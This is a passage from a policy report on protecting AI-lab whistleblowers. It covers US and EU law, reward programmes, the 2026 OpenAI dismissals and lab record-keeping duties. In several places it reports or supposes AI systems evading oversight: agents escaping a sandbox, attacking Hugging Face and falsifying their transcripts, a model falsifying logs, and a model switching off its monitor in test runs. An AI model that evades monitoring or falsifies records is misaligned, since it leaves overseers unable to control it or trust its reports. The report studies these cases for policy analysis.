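Rule 21F-17, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face dismissal if they discussed the matter without permission from the company's lawyers. The SEC did not have to show that the statement had stopped anyone from reporting to it, and knew of no such case. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones,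 and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken it.

Rule 21F-17 does not protect Leila, because a dangerous dosing fault falls under the SEC's authority only if the company has misled investors about it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from giving the Attorney General or a federal authority the warnings the law protects. Under the federal bill, no contract could take away an employee's rights, but a company could still ask her to sign one that appeared to. Gitau and colleagues therefore want a ban like the SEC's. An engineer without a lawyer who reads "all confidential information" in her contract will assume that it covers even the warnings she has a legal right to give.

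Evidence about a frontier model often includes technical details that the company could sue an employee for revealing as trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosure in a court document filed under seal. A company that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee.

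Marek could rely on that immunity, but Leila would struggle to because she suspects no violation. Grace would have an even weaker claim, since an outside evaluator is neither an official nor her lawyer. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files that an employee had no right to open, or guarantee that a lawsuit will be dismissed early. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was immune, but the judge let the case continue because it was not yet clear that he had taken them only to report wrongdoing. A potential whistleblower should therefore get legal advice before copying anything, and is safer pointing an agency to documents than taking them in bulk.

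Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company that dismisses an engineer after she sends technical details to an agency could therefore claim that it was protecting its secrets, not punishing her report. A court would have to decide the reason for the dismissal.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning. Both had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

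OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied publicly the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety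 team members*, 2026).

Each researcher gives a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its rules for such an investigation while Korbak was doing the work, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

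Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang's case concerns an executive's email account that OpenAI had let her use for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive message from the executive's account by accident and told the executive within minutes.

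All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a less monitorable design for OpenAI's models, which they said had damaged their work. They also mentioned rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Their letter makes no legal claim. In it, they ask OpenAI to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

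These accounts can't all be complete. If Wang only opened one email by accident and reported it at once, dismissal was remarkably harsh. OpenAI's silence proves little, because it may have evidence of something worse that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wants to protect or risking a lawsuit. But if the company gave Korbak its reasons only in conversation, there may be no record from the time of what it told him.

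Neither side has published the facts that determine whether any law protected the three. The most important are what each had reported and to whom. Speaking to METR would not be enough, for the same reason that Grace has no protection. If Korbak had also told a manager with authority to act that OpenAI was misleading the public about a catastrophic risk, that would probably be a protected disclosure. Balesni did speak to people with authority, but the law would protect him only if he was warning them of a breach or of a danger that SB 53 covers, not if he was arguing for a better industry policy. Opening an email is not a disclosure, so Wang would need to point to some other report.

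Under California's presumption, the burden would be on OpenAI from the start if any of them had made a protected report since early July, a period that includes the entire Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if it had begun looking into their handling of information before they reported anything. A court would also consider who decided to dismiss them and what that person knew, what the written policies required at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other people who shared similar material. OpenAI could use its access logs and investigation files to show that it would have dismissed them anyway, so it would have good reason to keep those records.

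Others disputed their dismissals from OpenAI before these three did. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, as colleagues often did, and that OpenAI had previously warned him over a memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. In January 2026, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor remaining staff can tell from these cases whether OpenAI retaliates, and that uncertainty may keep some staff quiet.

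### How broad should protection be?

Companies have serious reasons to want narrow whistleblower laws. A frontier developer's technical secrets may be worth billions of dollars, and a report about a weapons risk may contain instructions that would help someone build the weapon. If the law let any employee share such material with anyone they trusted, a spy or a careless colleague could claim to be a whistleblower.

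This is a good argument for limiting who may receive a report, but a much weaker one for limiting who may send it. Tomás has already seen the secrets, and an agency can keep his report as confidential as an employee's. The federal bill protects only reports made within the company or to officials, so extending it to more people would not protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Their proposal carries a real security risk, which they reduce only partly by excluding classified information.

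Unfounded reports are a harder problem. AI researchers disagree about which risks are serious, and an agency with a small staff could spend its time on speculation. LawAI accepts that people responsible for handling safety incidents are likely to send better-informed reports, which is an advantage of SB 53's narrow scope. But the standard of reasonable belief already excludes guesses, and Leila knows more about the dosing fault than anyone on the incident team, so a law that leaves her out also loses good information. An agency can sort through weak reports, as NASA's analysts do with pilots' reports, but it can't act on a report that Leila was too frightened to send.

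A stronger objection is about people whose job is to raise concerns. A safety researcher may warn her managers about something every month. If each warning were a protected disclosure, any dismissal would fall within 90 days of one, and the company would always start with the burden of proof. It could find it very difficult to dismiss someone who really had leaked its secrets. A company with a dated record of the misconduct should be able to rebut the presumption. Still, having to provide clear and convincing evidence might lead a cautious company to keep an incompetent safety researcher, or to avoid hiring outspoken ones.

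Grace's case is also difficult because, if the law protected everything an employee told an outside evaluator, companies would have a reason to invite fewer evaluators, and they are under little obligation to invite any. But an evaluator who hears only from staff the company has chosen, on subjects it has approved, may miss an important warning. Until the law covers such conversations, Grace's safest course is to report the missing warnings to the Attorney General as well, if she reasonably believes that the company's public account is misleading about a catastrophic risk, and to keep a dated copy of what she sent.

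## Reports to regulators, rewards and public disclosure

Suppose Grace writes to California's Attorney General about the missing warnings. Her report will help only if someone there can receive it safely, understand it, obtain the company's records and act on them.

Receiving a report safely is partly a technical problem. If Grace uploads a file from her work laptop, the company's security software may log the upload. A good reporting site doesn't store her internet address, encrypts what she sends and, like a good company hotline, lets officials ask her questions while she remains anonymous. Those questions matter because a first report nearly always leaves something out. If Grace forgot to say when the earlier warnings came, an official who couldn't ask her would have to request several months of messages, and the company could reasonably object.

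The official has to decide whether the agency has authority over the subject, how urgent the report is, and what evidence would show whether it is true. If she knows how AI companies work, she will tell the company the same day to stop deleting messages, and ask for the alerts and transcripts from particular dates. The company may refuse, so she needs legal power to compel it. If the records show that Grace was right, the agency must also be able to impose a penalty or make the company correct its account.

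### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

The SEC could demand documents and punish fraud long before 2008, but it still failed to use a detailed tip about Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager who reported remarkably steady profits. Harry Markopolos, whose Boston investment firm wanted him to copy Madoff's strategy, concluded that the profits were impossible and first wrote to the SEC in 2000. In November 2005 he sent a long memo titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. For example, Madoff had reported only a handful of losing months in more than 14 years, and his strategy would have needed more stock index options than existed on the exchange.

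The SEC opened an investigation of Madoff in 2006 and closed it without finding the fraud. He confessed in December 2008. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The staff who handled Markopolos's memo had little experience of this kind of fraud, and they discounted him partly because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. They caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. They never checked his trades with an independent source, although the central depository for American shares could have told them that he did not own what he claimed.

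Markopolos had no inside documents, and the people who knew for certain about the fraud worked for Madoff and did not report him. But anyone who understood options could check Markopolos's argument without having to trust him. An agency could repeat the SEC's mistake with an AI company if it asked whether the monitoring worked and accepted a presentation as the answer. Comparing the company's account with the computing cluster's logs would be the equivalent of calling the depository to check Madoff's trades.

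After the Madoff scandal, the SEC set up a central office to sort tips. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) expects the agency's new AI office to help it spot anomalies sooner and review documents faster. Software may well find a tip like Markopolos's among thousands of others, but an investigator still has to decide whether to act on it.

### Who would receive a report about AI

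The EU AI Office opened an online whistleblowing tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and receive follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. The office employs technical specialists and can now enforce the AI Act. On paper, it is the best equipped of the three recipients considered here. However, the tool covers only breaches of the AI Act, and an American who uses it might not be legally protected. SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk that go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and no court has decided whether the AI Office counts as a "government agency" under California's general whistleblower law.

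In California, companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), while employees send warnings about catastrophic risks to the Attorney General. This division could cause trouble for Marek, the security engineer whose company kept quiet about a model that had falsified its logs. He would probably write to the Attorney General, but only OES knows whether the company has reported the incident. LawAI urges the two offices to work closely together. Marek could also report the breach directly to OES under the general law.

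LawAI finds weaknesses at each later step too. Neither the Attorney General nor OES has to guarantee a whistleblower anonymity or confidentiality. The Attorney General's existing hotline mainly refers callers to other agencies. If a report describes a catastrophic risk but no broken law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and OES has no clear power to make a company change anything.

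Another problem is a lack of expertise. Ganz and Koch wrote in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California's government had almost none, although the Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. Every respondent to AIWI's survey of insiders doubted that a government would understand their concerns and act on them. One expert could recognise a serious report and know whom to call, but could not also rerun models, read large numbers of transcripts and cover for absent colleagues. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California also still has to decide how to sort information about AI incidents.

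Neither the AI Office nor the Californian offices have published figures on how many whistleblower reports they receive. SB 53 requires both Californian offices to produce anonymised annual summaries starting in January 2027. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, for the same reason that it is hard to interpret when a company hotline receives few.

LawAI points out that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has staff who test models, but it was designed to work with companies by agreement, not to punish them. The SEC has strong powers and long experience with informants, but its authority covers only securities law. Employees who want protection under SB 53 also have to consider who counts as a "federal authority", because LawAI warns that the term may not include members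 of Congress.

### Private lawsuits for the government

Two American programmes pay people who report wrongdoing. The older one, the False Claims Act, lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf when a company has cheated the government. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit. Dinesh Thakur received his share of the Ranbaxy settlement under this Act.

Suppose Ines's company sells its model to the Defense Department for $40 million, under a contract that requires working monitors, and falsely certifies that it has them. Her case would go through these steps:

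1. Ines's lawyer files the lawsuit in secret and gives the Justice Department her evidence. The company doesn't yet know about it.
2. The department investigates, and can demand documents. The law allows 60 days, but judges often extend this, sometimes by years.
3. The department takes over the case or declines to. If it declines, Ines can continue alone at her own expense.
4. If the company loses, it owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. On a loss of $10 million that would be at least $30 million.
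5. Ines receives between 15% and 30%, so at least $4.5 million here. The larger shares go to people who continue without the government.

In the year to September 2025, people filed 1,297 such suits, up from the previous record of 980, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers' suits accounted for over $5.3 billion of the year's total settlements and judgments. The government has not collected all of that total. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that it includes a $1.6 billion verdict, now under appeal, against the drug maker Janssen.

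Some defendants also argue that the system is unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce the government's rights. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected one version of this argument in September 2026 but sent two others back to the trial judge, and that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question.

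### The SEC's awards

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010. A whistleblower sends the SEC a form with information it doesn't already have, rather than suing anyone herself. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer represents her. She must report voluntarily, which means before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. If her information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and she has 90 days to claim an award. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the money collected, from a fund financed by companies' penalties.

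The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how staff set the percentage. Important information, help during the investigation and an internal report can raise it. Unreasonable delay, involvement in the misconduct and interference with the company's own reporting system can lower it. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less and none of those negative factors applies, the SEC presumes the whistleblower should get the full 30%.

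The totals vary a great deal from year to year, as WilmerHale's comparison shows:

| Year to September | Awards | People | Average award | Sanctions ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | $2.7 billion, adjusted |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | $1.1 billion |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Jessie Wang, 2026) found that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded that year by August, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) thinks the SEC has become stingier, although the agency still supports the programme. Both Wang's publication and Smoak's law firm favour large awards. But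 future awards may well shrink whatever the SEC's attitude, because they are a share of sanctions, which have fallen sharply.

### Would an award cover what an AI employee risks?

Suppose Ines's company falsely told investors that it monitored every agent, and the SEC collects $15 million for that statement. Ines could expect the full 30%, or $4.5 million.

Now suppose she earns $557,000 a year, half of it in salary, and would lose another $1.5 million in shares if she left. Gitau and colleagues cite the $557,000 figure for Anthropic engineers. If the company dismisses her and she is out of work for a year, she loses about $1.78 million in salary and shares. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 40%, her expected loss is about $711,000.

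The award would have to be about 16% likely for its expected value to match that ($711,000 ÷ $4.5 million). The true chance is probably much lower. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people, and paid 48 awards. Excluding those two people's tips, it paid about one award for every 310 tips. Awards relate to tips from earlier years and many tips are hopeless, so this is not a real success rate. But even if Ines's evidence gave her a 5% chance, her expected award would be only $225,000. At those odds, the SEC would have to collect at least $47 million for her expected award to reach $711,000, and she might wait years for the money.

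So an award won't persuade a well-paid AI engineer who is thinking only of money, but it might help one who already wants to report and worries about her mortgage. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Directive provides for rewards, and a reward based on SB 53's penalties would help less, since 30% of the $1 million maximum is $300,000. Many dangers that engineers worry about also involve no fraud on investors or the government.

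### What researchers have found

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In the working-paper version, employees account for 19% of cases, industry regulators for 16% and the media for 14%, and no group accounts for more than a fifth.

The researchers compared health care with other industries to test whether financial rewards lead employees to expose fraud. Health-care employees can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act because their companies receive so much government money. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had increased frivolous suits. However, health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and the study could include only frauds that somebody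 eventually exposed.

In 82% of the same study's cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of reporting. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing" unless they can bring a *qui tam* suit.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, isolates the effect of money better. It uses appeals court rulings that changed what whistleblowers could expect to gain from False Claims Act suits in only some parts of the country. When the expected gain rose, people filed more suits. The government investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the prospect of more money had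 mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

Whistleblowers also seem to help once a case has begun. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Andrew Call and colleagues, compared American enforcement actions for false financial statements. Cases with whistleblowers started sooner and ended in larger penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. An earlier draft estimated the differences at roughly $90 million in company penalties and two years in prison. Whistleblowers may have chosen to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavier penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for the size of the fraud, but severity is hard to measure.

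Rewards may also prevent fraud. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies first exposed to rewarded whistleblowing by the SEC's programme with companies already exposed to it under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22% in the newly exposed group. That is a large effect for a programme that costs taxpayers little, but the estimate is reliable only if the two groups were otherwise comparable.

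None of these studies covers AI safety. Fraud leaves financial records and money that can be recovered and shared with the whistleblower, while a disagreement about whether a model is too dangerous to release may leave neither. The finding that good reports come from people with access probably applies to AI safety too, but the effect of financial rewards may be larger or smaller.

### The case against rewards

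One objection to rewards is that people will let misconduct grow to collect a larger award. The rules discourage this, and in 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI reward would need a much stricter rule on delay, because another six months of fraud costs more money, while a dangerous model may do irreversible harm in that time.

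Most award winners had first reported internally, which suggests that staff will not go straight to the government, as companies fear. If an employee sends the SEC the same information within 120 days of an internal report, the SEC treats it as received on the date of that report. A woman known as Jane Doe complained inside her company but did not report to the SEC in time. She argued that her complaint had set off the events leading to a successful case. In May 2026 an appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026). The rule gives employees a reason to send the SEC a copy of any complaint at once, which companies don't want.

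The objection about weak claims is the most serious one for a small office. Two people sent almost half of the SEC's tips in 2025. The SEC can cope because it has sorting software and can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, as it did with five people that year. California's Attorney General would need similar tools and powers before offering money for reports about AI.

### When an insider may go public

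If Grace hears nothing from the Attorney General, she may consider telling a journalist. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive would protect her if she reasonably believed that she was revealing a breach of EU law, and any one of these conditions applied:

- She had reported to an authority, directly or after trying inside the company, and it had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases.
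- She had reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public was imminent or obvious, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- She had reasonable grounds to think that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

With a release two weeks away, Ines could not use the first of these. She might rely on the danger if the model could do irreversible harm, or on the risk to evidence if her company's chats were deleted after 24 hours. But a court would not decide whether her grounds were reasonable until after she had spoken.

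American law gives private employees much less protection for public disclosure. Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In 2011 an appeals court held in *Tides v. Boeing* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress, but not leaks to the press. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure either, even when danger is imminent.

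A whistleblower who goes to the press first can also lose the chance of an award. A man known as John Doe told journalists about misconduct at a large company. The SEC read the news reports, opened an investigation and won its case. He answered officials' questions for months but did not submit the SEC's form until more than eleven months after its staff first contacted him. The SEC refused him an award because, under its rules, he had not come forward voluntarily.

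In April 2026, a unanimous court upheld the rule in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rogers, 2026). Judge Rogers noted that the rule doesn't penalise people who tell the press at the same time as the SEC, or afterwards. But she ordered the SEC to reconsider Doe's request for an exemption, because it had rejected the request with hardly any explanation. Schepis (2025) had argued that such refusals undermine the law's purpose. That seems right in Doe's case, since the SEC got the information and used it. Still, the rule has a sensible aim: getting information to investigators before press coverage alerts the company and gives it a chance to delete its files.

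### Frances Haugen and the AI researchers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, prepared more carefully than most whistleblowers. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussions. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles that September, and her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC. Because the SEC has no authority over harm to teenagers, the complaints argued that Facebook had misled investors. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

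The best-known documents concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Facebook had to publish more of the research to make this argument, so outsiders could assess it.

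The SEC has never announced a case against the company over her complaints. But in October 2023, dozens of states sued Meta (formerly Facebook) over harm to young users, drawing on its internal research. Employees who later went to Congress said that Meta's lawyers began to screen research after the disclosures. If they are right, the disclosures also made Meta more guarded. Companies may therefore produce less evidence after a large leak, which is a reason to fix official channels so that fewer people need to leak.

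AI researchers who spoke publicly in 2026 mostly offered opinions instead of documents. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. The same week *The New York Times* published criticism of OpenAI's advertising plans by Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had just left the company. Neither released internal files, which made a lawsuit less likely but gave regulators little to investigate.

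The October letter from Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni was more specific. They described who had known about their work with outside researchers and which rules they thought applied, so an agency with the right powers would know which messages to request. They could do this without publishing anything secret. An engineer who has found a way around a model's safeguards can disclose less, because the details that would convince the public might also help an attacker. She can tell a journalist that she reported a serious fault, and when, and give the technical evidence only to the agency.

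## Record duties and access powers that now apply to frontier labs

An agency that receives an engineer's evidence will want to compare it with the company's files. Which files exist and whether the agency can demand them depend on the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Securities law adds some duties for companies that sell shares to the public, and state attorneys general have broad powers to investigate.

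### The three state laws

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to produce these documents:

- A published framework that describes how the company assesses catastrophic risk, judges its safeguards, and handles models that might get around oversight during internal use. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
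- A report on each new or substantially modified model, published no later than its release. It summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
- A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company sends this to OES, the state's emergency office, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing.
- A report to OES on any critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

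An incident report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Journalists can't obtain these reports or the internal-use summaries under California's public records law.

Under SB 53, a company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act sets no other retention period. Losing the unredacted originals isn't on its list of violations that carry a penalty, so the Attorney General would have to argue that the published document no longer complied. The Act also creates no power to inspect a company's files, so the Attorney General would need to use the general subpoena powers that California gives department heads.

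New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes most of these requirements, including the five-year rule. The New York State Senate's text differs from California's in a few useful ways. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, must agree to any change in the quarterly schedule and can add reporting requirements, for example about what a company learned after an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

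Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), from January 2027 companies must send incident reports to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, and internal-use summaries to the emergency agency. From January 2028 they must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Legislators removed an audit requirement from New York's bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

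The Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and make no copies. METR explains that the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and published what it had to, not whether its models are safe. This is still an advance, because if Ines's company had promised in its framework to suspend internal use whenever a monitor failed, an auditor who read the team's messages could discover that it had not done so.

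### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their adversarial tests and serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

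The Code of Practice adds detail for companies that signed it. Before releasing a model in the EU, they send the AI Office a report that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. They also agree to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk assessments, and records of those decisions could reveal why a manager let work continue.

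European incident reports must be much more detailed than California's. A signatory must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and say how it has responded. According to METR, the signatory must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand this documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times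 California's maximum for one violation. The Code is voluntary, so a company that breaks one of its retention periods isn't automatically fined, but it would have to show in some other way that it had complied with the Act.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. They did not postpone the documentation duties for general-purpose models or the start of enforcement in August. They also put the AI Office in charge of overseeing most products that a company builds on its own model, so one authority can now trace a fault in a product back to the model.

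| Record | Retention period | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and release reports | Five years for redacted information | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California: internal-use summaries and incident reports | None | OES | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027: the same documents | Five years for redacted information | The public, or the new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
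| Illinois, from 2027: internal-use summaries and incident reports | Broadly as in California | The emergency agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2028: annual audit report | As long as the model is in use, plus five years | The public, with redactions; officials may ask for access | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU: model, evaluations and safeguards | Ten years after release, under the Code | The AI Office, on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
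| EU: incident documentation | Five years, under the Code | The AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### A published conclusion and the evidence behind it

Suppose a company tests whether its new model will switch off a monitor, and the model does so in 3 of 200 runs. If the company redacts that figure from its release report for security reasons, SB 53 requires it to keep the figure for five years. But if the report says only that the model "rarely" interferes with monitoring, the company has redacted nothing. It can then delete all 200 transcripts the next day, unless it expects a lawsuit or investigation or has promised in its framework to keep them.

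So a company that writes less down has fewer records to keep. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that "rarely" was one. But that would be very hard to prove without the transcripts, particularly as the Act excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

New York first enacted a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of any changes, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* still has that wording. The same period applied to testing records, according to the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, and the bill required enough detail for outsiders to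 repeat the tests. The March amendment replaced these requirements with California's narrower clause. Compliance is now simpler because companies have similar duties in both states, but the law no longer entitles an investigator in New York to expect that the test results still exist.

The Illinois retention period is longer, but it covers the auditor's report, which is a conclusion about the evidence. The EU comes closest to preserving the evidence, because its Code covers detailed descriptions of evaluations and their results. But a description of 200 runs can't replace the 200 transcripts, and METR could not have detected the falsified transcripts at OpenAI from descriptions.

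A company can create a stricter duty for itself by promising in its framework to keep test records, since SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to, including one on loss of control. That may have violated SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Anyone can check a website for a missing report, but outsiders would not see that a company had published a report and deleted the test records behind it.

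### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July 2026. If this was a critical safety incident under SB 53, the company had until 4 August to tell OES. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to, partly because the law excludes safety evaluations. The conclusion is probably right, but the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

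- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, and they did evade OpenAI's control. Both are on the law's list, but the damage came nowhere near its thresholds.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control, again without injuries.
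- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the last of these supports a serious argument for reporting. OpenAI designed its test to find out whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Agents also falsified some of their transcripts. OpenAI could answer that the falsification did not affect its monitoring, as far as it could tell, and that taking over a server is not in itself deception. It could also dispute that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could reasonably decide either way, and if they decide against reporting, OES may never learn that the question came up.

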